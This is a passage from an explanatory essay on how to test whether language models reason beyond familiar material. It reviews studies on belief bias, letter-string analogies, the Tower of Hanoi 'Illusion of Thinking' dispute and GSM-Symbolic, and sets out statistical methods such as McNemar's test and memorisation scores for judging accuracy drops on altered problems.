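The average gap was 27 points on the syllogisms and only 4 on CounterLogic, so the headline figure of 14 depends heavily on the choice of problems. For the other four sets, Joishy and colleagues had no labels showing which conclusions were true and used the models' own judgements, so the two groups of problems may also have differed in difficulty. The reasoning models had almost no gap on the syllogisms but lost between 9 and 15 points on two of these four sets.

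A simple change to the prompt removed much of the bias. The researchers first asked the model whether the conclusion was true, then asked in a second message whether it followed from the premises. GPT-4o's accuracy on valid syllogisms with false conclusions rose from 76.1% to 99.8%, although the first question gave no help with the logic. GPT-4o evidently knew how to check validity but had often failed to do it. The change didn't help every model. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the same problems fell from 91.7% to 76.1%.

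Some models now show hardly any belief bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found it in 12 of 14 models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell only from 100% to 98.6% when logic and belief conflicted. Training a model to reason at length doesn't guarantee a small drop, since Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking, a reasoning model, fell from 86.3% to 58.3%.

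### The dispute over letter strings

A letter-string problem might ask what *i j k l* should change to if *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*. Most people say *i j k m*, because the last letter of the first string moved one step along the alphabet. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced these problems to study how people make analogies. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 beat the average of 57 university students on most types of letter-string problem. They concluded that the model had developed an ability to reason by analogy without training on the task.

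GPT-3 had certainly met the alphabet in training, and it may have met letter-string problems too, since several websites discuss them. Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, therefore shuffled the alphabet and printed the new order above each problem:

*xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse*

They also made some problems skip a letter. The table shows how the same kind of problem looks in each version.

| Version | Example | Problem | Answer |
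|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alphabet, next letter | a b c d → a b c e | i j k l | i j k m |
| Shuffled alphabet, next letter | b f z t → b f z n | p d i c | p d i s |
| Shuffled alphabet, next letter but one | x y l k → x y l b | t n j r | t n j a |

The 121 students did about as well on the altered problems as on the originals. GPT-3's accuracy on problems with both changes was below 10% for four of the six types. It did much better on the other two, which involved deleting a repeated letter and putting letters back in order. Neither requires finding a new letter in the shuffled alphabet.

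*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) used a more gradual test, moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and also included alphabets made of symbols. In a comprehension check, GPT-4 named the next letter in a shuffled or symbol alphabet every time and the previous one at least 97% of the time. Some problems also required generalising, for example by applying a change shown with letters to numbers or to a string in reverse order. The table gives average accuracy across the alphabets.

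| Solver | No generalisation | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-3 | 48.8% | 33.3% | 19.4% | 16.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0% | 17.5% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 27.1% | 21.9% | 19.5% |

(The symbol alphabets count only towards the first two columns, and for GPT-3 only towards the first.)

On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed roughly level however strange the alphabet was, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. But people's accuracy also dropped considerably when a problem combined a symbol alphabet with one generalisation. With three generalisations, people and models did badly on every alphabet, including the ordinary one, so a strange alphabet could not lower their accuracy much further.

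Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabets were testing something other than analogical reasoning, because a model has to work out each letter's position to solve the problems and language models are bad at counting. They gave Hodel and West's problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. In one problem, *q a h v* becomes *q a h m*, and the model has to change *k w b f* in the same way. GPT-4 wrote code that numbered the letters from 0 and found that the last letter had moved from position 15 to 17. It then moved *f* from 6 to 8 and correctly answered *k w b t*.

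When GPT-4 could use code, it did about as well as the 196 people who were given the same kinds of problem, but it did much worse without code. Its score with code was nearly the same on a newly shuffled alphabet, so it wasn't remembering published answers. The reply gives good evidence that GPT-4 could often find the right relation in an unfamiliar alphabet, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it only matched familiar strings.

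The improvement with code is much weaker evidence that counting was the problem, because the two conditions also differed in how much reasoning GPT-4 wrote. It usually wrote out a long chain of reasoning when it used code, but had instructions to give only the answer when it didn't. The written reasoning alone might have produced much of the improvement, and a third condition with reasoning but no code would have shown how much.

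Lewis and Mitchell also deny that the problems require counting. To continue *p d i c*, a solver only has to see that *s* comes after *c*, and the comprehension check showed that GPT-4 could do that. This objection is good for problems that use the next letter, but counting is more plausibly required for those that skip a letter, since the solver has to notice the size of the step and repeat it.

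A model that matches people overall can also have uneven results across problem types. Going by the error counts in the reply, GPT-4 with code solved 70 of 120 problems, or 58%, though with so few problems that figure could easily be off by nine points. It solved 19 of the 20 problems that involved replacing the last letter, but none of the 20 that involved repairing a sequence with one wrong letter. When it had to extend a sequence by skipping a letter, it got nine out of ten wrong because it used the usual step of one without checking. Webb and colleagues take this as more evidence that GPT-4 has trouble counting, but it could equally be a habit from ordinary problems.

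Some answers counted as errors were reasonable. In one example, *x k l y w* becomes *x y l k w*, which puts the letters in the order of the shuffled alphabet but also swaps the second and fourth letters. Putting *h r q a j* in alphabet order gives *j r q a h*, which counts as correct. Swapping its second and fourth letters gives *h a q r j*, which counts as an error. Such alternative rules accounted for 46% of GPT-4's errors with code, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

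The counting explanation doesn't cover another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. In this test, the solver had to fill in the missing entry in a grid of numbers, such as the last number in the rows 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 _. Webb and colleagues had invented these puzzles for their 2023 study and always left the bottom right entry blank. Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank, and in a separate test replaced the digits with symbols.

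| Solver | Original grids | Symbols for digits | Blank moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 79.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% |

(The symbol version left out grids in which the numbers rise or fall in steps, because the symbols have no natural order.)

Replacing the digits made almost no difference to any of the scores. Moving the blank lowered GPT-4's score by 33 points but raised people's by about 6, so the model's drop looks worse when compared with the human results. GPT-4 could locate the blank in all nine positions that the researchers checked. The drop may have occurred because a model can fill a blank at the end by continuing the text, as it learned to do in training.

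A third test gave a less clear result. People and GPT-4 read a story and picked which of two others was analogous to it. When Lewis and Mitchell paraphrased the correct story, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%. People's drop was more than half as large as GPT-4's, and 18 stories are too few to establish that the difference is real. The order of the two answer choices affected only GPT-4, which chose correctly for all 18 stories when the right answer came first and for 13 when it came second, while people scored 78% either way.

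Lewis and Mitchell didn't test reasoning models, so their results are weak evidence about current ones. The closest evidence comes from number grids in *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025). When the range of possible values grew from 10 to 1,000, o1's accuracy fell only from 88% to 86%, and o3-mini's from 86.6% to 81%. The drops were larger on arithmetic relations, about 12 and 21 points respectively, but larger numbers also make the arithmetic harder. These tests used 100 problems each and changed neither the alphabet nor the position of the blank, so they don't settle the dispute over letter strings.

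### What a fair comparison needs

Even when people and models get the same items, the test conditions can favour one side. In the letter-string studies, people had time to think and could revise an answer before submitting it, while the GPT models had to answer at once. Lewis and Mitchell defend this difference because the original claim was about models that answer without special prompting. The test is therefore fair for that claim, but it is a poor comparison of what people and models can do at their best.

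Identical instructions can be unfair too. Lewis and Mitchell tried giving the models instructions like those for people, including a worked example, but used a shorter prompt because the models did better with it. Lampinen and colleagues note that showing people examples of wrong answers can help them learn but generally makes models do worse, perhaps because a model infers that it should sometimes answer wrongly. Testers should make sure the task is clear to both people and models, even if that takes different wording, and report how many prompts they tried on the models.

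Practice may have raised people's scores, since each of Lewis and Mitchell's participants solved 14 problems in a row, while the models started fresh on each one. The Tower of Hanoi results suggest that people may need a few attempts before they can use what they know in a new setting. Comparing people's first answers with their later ones would show whether practice helped.

Tools affect people's performance too. *Thinking With a Mouse* reports that people solved a monster version of the Tower of Hanoi in half the time when they could move the pieces on a screen instead of using pencil and paper. Letting GPT-4 use code is therefore not cheating in itself, but its score is for GPT-4 with code, just as a person's score can be for a person with pencil and paper.

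Low human scores may partly reflect a lack of effort. Lewis and Mitchell used attention checks to exclude careless participants. Lampinen and colleagues offered a second group a bonus of 50 pence for a correct answer to the Wason task, but it made no significant difference. Participants who took longer did better, but this doesn't prove that more time would have helped the others, since people who are good at such problems may also be more willing to work on them. Scores also depend on who is tested. On the simplest letter strings, Lewis and Mitchell's online participants did better than the students in the 2023 study. To find out whether a variant is harder for people with the skill, a tester needs participants who have shown that they have it, because an average over everyone who signed up may include many people without it.

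People and models can be compared on more than accuracy. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) recommends checking whether their errors and response times change with problem difficulty in the same way. This check helps show whether a model reasons like a person, but a model can be competent without reasoning like one.

Firestone argues that comparisons should allow for the different limits of people and machines, either by giving both the same constraints or by adapting the task to each. A person who sees an image for a fraction of a second is taking a different test from a program that can process every pixel. Millière and Rathkopf warn against overlooking side demands, such as an awkward answer format, that can make a competent model fail. They also warn against dismissing a method as not real competence just because people don't use it. On their view, GPT-4's numbering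 of the letters counts as a way of solving the problem if it works across alphabets, even though hardly anyone would do it by hand.

This also means that a model's mistakes count against it even when people make the same ones. A model that accepts invalid arguments because the conclusion is believable has a limited command of logic, even if many people do the same, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores show that a model can largely avoid this bias. Hodel and West argue that adults would probably beat children on letter-string problems, but nobody would conclude that children can't reason by analogy. They therefore used their students only to check that the altered problems were reasonable, and judged GPT-3 by whether its own accuracy dropped when the alphabet changed.

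## What else can cause a drop, and how can a test rule it out?

People's scores show how much harder a change makes the problems for people, but not what caused the rest of a model's drop. A hypothetical test helps separate the possible causes. A tester moves 200 published word problems about weekly schedules to an imaginary country where a week has eight days. A model answers every original and every variant once.

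| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 150 | 30 |
| Original wrong | 12 | 8 |

The model solves 180 of the originals (90%) and 162 of the variants (81%), a drop of 9 points. A habit of multiplying by 7, which the tester is looking for, may explain the drop, but it could have several other causes.

### Harder sums, unclear rules and missing skills

The eight-day week may make the arithmetic harder. For example, 13 × 7 is 91 but 13 × 8 is 104, so some answers gain a digit. To control for this, the tester can write a third version of each problem that keeps the seven-day week but uses new numbers that make the arithmetic as hard as in the variants. If the model scores 84% on these, then 6 of the 9 points lost are not due to the unusual week.

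GSM-Symbolic, the set of school problems with new names and numbers, lacked a control like this. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, examined one of its templates. The original problem had 62 toys, but the template's totals ranged from 100 to 500. They measured how often two small models got plain additions wrong and used this to estimate the effect of the larger numbers. By this estimate, Phi-3.5-mini would get all three of the template's calculations right 82.1% of the time, compared with 86.6% for numbers close to the original ones. That 4.5-point difference is most of the model's 5.9-point drop on the whole benchmark. But the estimated difference for Llama 3 8B was only 0.8 points, and one template may not represent the other 99.

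In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) checked all 100 templates and found that the variants tended to contain larger numbers. They reran 20 open models and found a statistically significant change in accuracy for eight. When they adjusted for the size of the numbers in each problem, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. The larger numbers may explain only part of the change in those four, because an adjusted effect can lose significance without falling to zero.

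The model may also have failed to understand the new rule. If the rule is that a week has eight days, the tester can check this by asking how many days there are in two weeks (16). Instructions about the form of the answer can also cause a drop. When Długosz and colleagues changed the layout of the worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B returned many empty answers. Counting these as wrong would measure the effect of the layout, so it is better to use one layout for both versions and count empty answers separately.

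A model may also understand the rule and know how to solve the problem but lack another skill that the variant needs. Critics suspected that counting was such a skill in the letter-string problems. Długosz and colleagues tested for weak arithmetic by asking models to write a short program for each problem, which a computer then ran. Phi-2's accuracy fell significantly on the variants when it had to calculate in words, but not when it wrote programs, so they concluded that its difficulty was mainly arithmetic. Writing a program may also change how a model reads a problem, though, so a tester should also give the model the calculations alone. If it can't work out 137 × 8, its failure on a story that needs this calculation is weak evidence that it can't reason about eight-day weeks.

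### Output limits and the dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Models often write more when a problem is unusual, so a limit on length can lower scores on the variants more than on the originals. The reasoning effort the tester selects can also affect the size of the drop. Singh and colleagues found that GPT-5 lost 12.9 points on the GSM-Plus problems with new stories at minimal effort and 9.1 at medium effort. GPT-5.1 lost about 18.5 at both settings, so more effort doesn't always reduce the drop.

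The best-known dispute about output limits began when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle. They made the puzzles larger rather than less familiar, but their critics' objections also apply to altered tasks. One puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves with *n* discs, or 31 moves with five discs, 255 with eight and 1,023 with ten. Models had to list every move, and a single illegal move counted as failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five discs, but the models' accuracy collapsed at around eight. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

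Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the length of the answers, not weak reasoning, had caused the collapse. At about ten tokens per move, a solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 discs and 82,000 for 13, and most of the models could write only 64,000. This objection is right for the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues later removed those with more than 12 discs. But a solution for eight discs takes only about 2,600 tokens, well within the limit. Lawsen suggested that models stop early because they wrongly expect to run out of room, and quoted one that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

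For the smaller puzzles, the position of the first mistake is good evidence against the explanation that models stop early to save space. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first illegal move typically came around move 40 with eight discs and within the first 100 moves with ten. Stopping to save space would leave the list of moves unfinished, but it would not explain an illegal move before that point. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the explanation directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used puzzles of up to eight discs with a budget of 30,000 tokens, and found that the budget was not the main obstacle.

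Lawsen's other main objection was stronger. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues had included such puzzles and counted every answer to them as a failure. They later removed the unsolvable puzzles as well, and pointed out that the models they tested had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, even though the solution for three pairs takes only 11 moves.

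Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That puzzle is easier than its size suggests, because a boat for four allows a simple routine. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the routine repeats until everyone is across, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. The model had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where no such routine works. Its success with 100 pairs shows that it could write out a long, repetitive solution without a mistake.

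Lawsen also asked models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, and in a small number of trials they nearly always wrote a correct one. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs probably appear in the training data, which does make a correct program weak evidence of competence. But failing to list all 255 moves of the eight-disc solution correctly is also weak evidence that a model has no procedure, because even a small chance of a slip on each move makes an error likely somewhere in the list. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles. A constant error rate of about 0.67% per move would produce that result, and would let the model solve 81% of the five-disc puzzles but only 3% of the nine-disc ones. Because each added disc roughly doubles the number of moves, accuracy would drop sharply within a few discs even if the model's method never changed.

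Shojaee and colleagues tested whether slips come from the random way a model normally picks each token. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely token, it did worse and solved no eight-disc puzzles. That rules out random choice as the main cause, but the most likely token can itself be a slip.

They also gave models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, which hardly helped, and took this as a sign that the models couldn't follow logical steps. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, saw a similar result but explained it differently. They gave three models a simple rule for choosing each move and labelled the discs in random order, so that a memorised list of moves would be wrong. Accuracy still fell as they asked for more moves. A formula in which small errors build up as the model processes a long text fit their data much better than one with a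 constant, independent chance of error. They conclude that these small errors explain the fall better than a failure of reasoning.

A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many smooth declines, so the fit alone is only moderate evidence. The formula failed in one test, when Gemini 2.5 Pro could use any method to add long numbers, and worked again when the model had to use a fixed method. This suggests the formula isn't flexible enough to fit everything.

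*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) further supports the idea that models can carry out individual steps but not a long series of them. Its system gave each step to a separate model call, took votes on the answers and discarded suspicious ones. It solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes more than a million moves. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found that two frontier models still failed at another kind of task when it was very long and they had no tools, but did much better when they could run code. It also reports that all the longest requests without tools had finished, a simple check that every test with long answers should include.

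Claude Opus wrote most of Lawsen's comment, and Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as having meant it as "obvious satire". Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismisses it as an error-ridden joke. An early version of the comment did overestimate how much the models had to write, but the unsolvable puzzles were a real flaw in the original study.

### Faulty and ambiguous variants

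Most faults are less clear-cut than a puzzle with no solution. Suppose one of the 200 problems says that a bakery closes at weekends and asks how many loaves it sells in a week. In an eight-day week, the extra day could be a working day or part of the weekend, so the bakery could be open for six days or five. A model loses a mark if it picks the reading the tester didn't intend.

The tester should have several people solve every variant without seeing the answer, and recheck any they disagree on. The tester should check all 200 pairs, not only the 30 in which the model failed the variant. If the tester checks only those 30 and discards six as faulty, the drop shrinks from 9 points to 6.2 (12 out of 194). That figure would be too low if other pairs also had faults, such as a mistake in the original that made the model lose a mark.

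*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) shows how much ambiguity can lower accuracy. It repeats the experiment in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to each problem, such as the one about small kiwis. They hadn't released those problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. GPT-5.5 then judged the added sentence to be irrelevant in only 117 of them. Accuracy on the full set fell by about as much as in the original study, but on the 117, three models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of these losses was statistically distinguishable from zero.

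Many of the original failures may therefore have been reasonable answers to unclear questions. The number is uncertain, because GPT-5.5 judged only 12% of the sentences irrelevant while a second model judged 36% irrelevant, and the two agreed only slightly more often than chance. A model may also call a sentence ambiguous for the same reason that the sentence misleads other models, and the filter would then remove difficult problems along with faulty ones. The losses remained indistinguishable from zero under either model's judgements, but human judgements would be more convincing.

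Scoring can go wrong even when the problem is clear. If the answer is "3 weeks and 2 days", a program that reads only the last number will record 2. Singh and colleagues found that programs like this sometimes missed correct answers, and added a language model as a second marker. Such errors create a false drop if they are more common on the variants than on the originals.

### Problems chosen because a model passed or failed them

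Keeping only the problems a model has solved can produce a drop by luck alone. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of solving any problem, original or variant. The tester tries it on a large pool of originals, keeps 200 that it solved, and writes variants of those. The originals now have a score of 100%, because the tester has removed every one on which the model was unlucky. The variants are no harder for the model, but the tester has not filtered them, so they will score about 90%. If the tester runs the 200 originals again, they will also score about 90%.

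The same thing happens in reverse if a tester keeps the variants that a model failed. Using other models to choose the problems, as in GSM-SEM, weakens the effect but doesn't remove it, since the same problems tend to be hard for different models.

Running the originals a second time corrects only for luck. Some originals may be easier for a model because of a lasting feature, such as unusually clear wording that the variants lack, and they will still be easy on the second run. Picking the originals at random, before testing any model on them, is safer. A tester who wants only hard problems can select whole pairs by a rule that treats the original and the variant alike.

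### Could the 9 points be chance?

The model's scores would have been slightly different with another 200 problems or on another run. To check whether chance could explain the drop, the tester can use McNemar's test, which excludes the 158 pairs in which the model got both versions right or both wrong, since they don't favour either version. If the eight-day week made no difference, each of the remaining 42 pairs would be equally likely to favour either version, and we would expect about 21 on each side. The actual split was 30 to 12. If the eight-day week made no difference, the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be about 0.8%.

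The test shows that chance is an unlikely explanation but not how large the real drop might be. To estimate that, give each pair a score of 1 if the model solved only the original, −1 if it solved only the variant, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the drop:

(30 − 12) / 200 = 0.09

The average of the squared scores is 42/200 = 0.21, so the variance is 0.21 − 0.09² = 0.2019. The standard error, which measures how much the drop would typically vary between samples of 200 pairs, is

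√(0.2019 / 200) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 3 to 15 points. The drop is probably real, but it could be small or quite large.

The two percentages alone are not enough to calculate this interval. Suppose the model had solved both versions in 160 pairs, only the original in 20, only the variant in 2 and neither in 18. Its scores would still be 90% and 81%, but the interval would run from about 5 to 13 points, because there would be fewer pairs in which the model solved only the variant.

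Familiarity with the originals can't explain the 12 pairs in which the model solved only the variant. In some of these, the model probably made a random mistake on the original, and many of the 30 pairs in which it solved only the original may also be due to random mistakes. Asking every question several times reduces this noise, but not the noise from having only 200 problems.

Writing many variants of a few problems doesn't fully solve that either, because a model tends to succeed or fail on all the variants of one problem together. If each problem has *m* variants and the results on them have correlation ρ, then *n* variants carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ten variants of each of 20 problems and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 variants carry only as much information as about 36 separate problems.

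### The statistical criticism of GSM-Symbolic

GSM-Symbolic has 5,000 variants but only 100 originals, so most of the noise in comparing the two scores comes from the originals. Phi-3.5-mini solved 88 of the originals, which gives a 95% interval of 80% to 93% for its true accuracy on problems of that kind. Its score on the variants, 82.1%, falls inside that interval.

Ivanova and colleagues tested each of the 25 models in the original study separately. Only three did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better. They also tested models as a group, using one from each of seven families because related models tend to have similar results. With the largest model from each family, the probability of differences this large by chance was 4.7%, and with the smallest it was 7.8%. This is weak evidence of a general drop.

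They didn't have the models' answers to individual questions, so they couldn't pair each original with its variants. Without pairing, real drops are usually harder to detect. Długosz and colleagues had those answers because they had rerun the models themselves. Their statistical model gave each template its own level of difficulty, and they checked its results by repeatedly resampling the 100 templates. They found a significant change in eight of 20 models. In 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone should produce about one false alarm, so eight is hard to dismiss, even though some of the models are closely related.

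Długosz and colleagues emphasise that 12 of the 20 models showed no significant change. But with only 100 originals, a real drop of three or four points would often go undetected, so this doesn't show that accuracy held up in those 12. The criticism does undermine the broad conclusion that language models only match patterns, because drops this uncertain can't support it. Even among the other eight models, the causes seemed to differ. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the researchers found no explanation except patterns learned in training, though they concede that high sensitivity to prompt format could have the same effect. They tested only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest models.

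Noise can't explain the much larger losses from irrelevant sentences, which were significant for every model that Ivanova and colleagues checked. Ambiguity is the more serious objection to those results.

### Is the drop larger than people's?

Suppose the tester also gives the 200 pairs to people who are good at such problems, and their accuracy falls by 6 points with a standard error of 3. The model's extra drop is 9 − 6 = 3 points. Both drops are uncertain, so the standard error of the difference is larger than either of theirs:

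√(3.2² + 3²) ≈ 4.4 points

The 95% interval for the extra drop runs from about −6 to 12 points. It includes both 0 and 10, so the tester can't conclude either that the model lost more than people did or that it lost the same amount.

Testing each drop separately and comparing the results would be a mistake. If people had lost 5 points, only the model's drop would have been statistically significant, and a careless report might conclude that only the model was affected. But the difference between the two drops would be 4 points, still with a standard error of 4.4, which is not statistically significant.

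The tester would need about eight times as much data from both the model and the people for an extra drop of 3 points to just reach significance. Calculating the difference for each problem may help, since the model and the people answered the same questions and some variants are probably harder for everyone.

### Four ways to state the result

Testers can summarise the same answers in several ways, which can make a result look better or worse.

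| Measure | Definition | In the example | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | Accuracy on originals minus accuracy on variants | 9 points | Scores are close to the top or bottom of the scale |
| Relative drop | Drop divided by accuracy on originals | 10% | Accuracy on originals is low |
| Consistency across variants | Share of problems solved in every version | 75% | Tests differ in how many versions or repeats they use |
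| Ratio of unfamiliar to familiar performance | Result on variants divided by result on originals | 0.9 for accuracy, 1.9 for errors | Familiar performance is close to chance, or familiar errors are close to zero |

The relative drop helps compare strong and weak solvers, as it did with the chess players, but it exaggerates small changes in weak models. A fall from 4% to 2% is a relative drop of 50% but may involve only a few answers.

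The drop and the relative drop can even have opposite signs. In Singh and colleagues' results, paraphrasing lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 0.07 points at medium effort, but the published relative figure shows a gain of 0.42%. This is probably because the two figures weight problems with many variants differently. Neither change matters in practice, but a reader needs to know how the tester calculated the averages.

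Random mistakes also lower consistency. In the example, a model whose mistakes on the two versions were independent would solve both in about 73% of pairs (0.9 × 0.81), so a consistency of 75% is close to what random errors would produce.

Pleiss and colleagues use the ratio for chess and define it for either a score or a loss. The choice matters because the model in the example kept 90% of its accuracy but made nearly twice as many errors. They also point out that the ratio is meaningful only if the model does better than chance on familiar material. On four-option questions, a model that falls from 30% to 27% also has a ratio of 0.9, but its original score was already close to the 25% expected from guessing.

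### What a report should state

A reader who wants to judge what caused a drop needs the following:

- how the tester chose the problems, and whether any model's answers influenced the choice
- what each change altered, and the evidence that the variants are no harder, such as scores on fresh problems under the usual rules
- who checked the problems, how often they disagreed, and how many pairs they removed
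- the full prompts, and the results of any comprehension check or test of a side skill
- the exact model, its reasoning effort, its tools and its token limit
- the share of answers to each version that were empty or cut off
- how the tester extracted and marked the answers, and how often a second marker disagreed
- how many wrong answers match what the usual rule would give (in the example, a seven-day week)
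- all four counts from the table of pairs, with an interval for the drop
- the number of separate problems, variants per problem and runs per question, and how the tester averaged them
- how many models, prompts and measures the tester tried, including those that showed nothing
- people's scores on both versions, who the people were, and an interval for the difference between their drop and the model's

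## What counts as evidence of competence beyond familiar material?

A drop in accuracy can have causes other than familiarity, and a model can also keep its score steady without being competent. For example, once testers publish a set of variants, later models may train on them, just as earlier models trained on the originals. A model may then do equally well on both sets because it has seen both.

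### Training on the variants

With *f* and *c* as before (the share of the originals that a model has memorised, and its accuracy on everything else), let *g* be the share of the variants that it has memorised. Then

drop = (*f* − *g*)(1 − *c*)

In the earlier example, a model with *f* = 0.6, *g* = 0 and *c* = 0.5 had a drop of 30 points. If its successor has also memorised half of the variants, the drop is 5 points, although the successor still gets only half of unseen problems right. A small drop can therefore mean either that *c* is close to 1 or that the model has memorised much of both sets.

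Keeping the variants secret protects the exact items but not their template. Anyone can use the 100 GSM-Symbolic templates to generate thousands of practice problems, and a model trained on them should cope with names and numbers it has never seen. Developers already do much the same when models score poorly on a new test.

Training on variants can also teach a model a more general procedure. A model that practises the bakery problem with weeks of five, six and eight days may learn to read the length of the week from the prompt instead of always multiplying by 7. To find out how general the new procedure is, a tester has to change something that the practice problems kept fixed, such as the number of hours in a day. Even then, the changed problem will contain some familiar fragments. Scrambled chess boards do too, which is why chess masters keep a small advantage on them.

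### When memorisation and skill grow together

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, controlled what their models were trained on, using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In an invented example, Ada says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that they are both knights. If Ben were a knight, his statement would make Ada a knight too, but then her statement about him would be false. So Ben is a knave and Ada is a knight. Changing Ben's statement to "Only one of us is a knight" reverses the answer, making Ben the knight and Ada the knave.

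A program generated the puzzles, made small changes to them, and worked out the new answers. The changed puzzles had different solutions but needed the same kind of reasoning and were about as hard. Other changes, such as using unusual names or reordering the statements, affected only the language.

Xie and colleagues define a memorisation score as the share of all puzzles that a model solves in the original version but not consistently after a small change:

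score = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

The consistency ratio is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. In the eight-day week example, the model solved 180 of 200 originals but failed the variants of 30 of those, so its score would be 30/200, or 0.15. Its drop was only 0.09, because the 12 pairs in which it solved only the variant offset some of those failures.

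Random mistakes raise this score too. If a model with no memory of the puzzles solves each version independently with probability *a*, its score against a single change will be *a*(1 − *a*), which can reach 0.25. A score below 0.25 is weak evidence of memorisation unless the tester also repeats the unchanged puzzles.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, from two people to eight. Memorisation scores on the eight-person training puzzles reached about 0.5, twice what random mistakes could produce. Memorisation scores were also higher on training puzzles than on new ones, as expected if the score measures memory. Changes to the logic hurt the models' performance more than changes to the wording. When the prompt swapped the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, the models got almost nothing right.

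The models seem to have learned more than recitation, because training also raised their accuracy on new puzzles, including puzzles with more or fewer people than those in the training data. Accuracy rose even when the training data gave only the final answers, with no reasoning. There are about 10<sup>24</sup> possible eight-person puzzles of the type Xie and colleagues used, so the test puzzles are very unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data.

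A model can become more consistent while its memorisation score rises. The score is the share of training puzzles it solves multiplied by the share of those it fails after a small change. Suppose a model at first solves 20% of the puzzles and fails 80% of those after a change. Its score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and it consistently solves 4% of the puzzles. After more training, it solves 95% and fails half of those after a change. Its score rises to 0.475, and the share it solves consistently rises to 47.5%. These numbers are invented, but Xie and colleagues saw the same pattern in Llama3-8B, whose memorisation score rose during training while it failed a smaller share of its solved puzzles after a change.

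Part of the gain may have come from learning the form of an answer. A program marked answers by looking for keywords, so a model could score higher by learning how to lay out its conclusion. Xie and colleagues also found that training on worked steps helped even when the steps contained errors, which suggests that models can benefit from seeing what a solution looks like. However, layout alone doesn't easily explain why the models' answers also became more consistent when the logic changed.

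The new puzzles still had knights, knaves and the same logical connections between statements, so the study is evidence of a procedure that carries over within one family of puzzles. The study also means that memorisation doesn't prove a model is incompetent, so a tester who finds that a model has memorised a benchmark should test it on new problems before deciding what it can't do.

### Tracing answers to training documents

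Another approach is to ask which training documents made a model's answer more likely. In principle, one could remove a document, retrain the model and see how the answer changes. That would take far too much computation for a large model, so *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) uses an approximation called an influence function.

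The method calculates how a small change to each of the model's internal numbers would affect the answer, and how training on a document would change those numbers. If training on the document would change them in a direction that makes the answer more likely, the document has a positive influence. The calculation also corrects for the way the numbers affect one another. An influence of 1 means the document raises the logarithm of the answer's probability by 1, which makes the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

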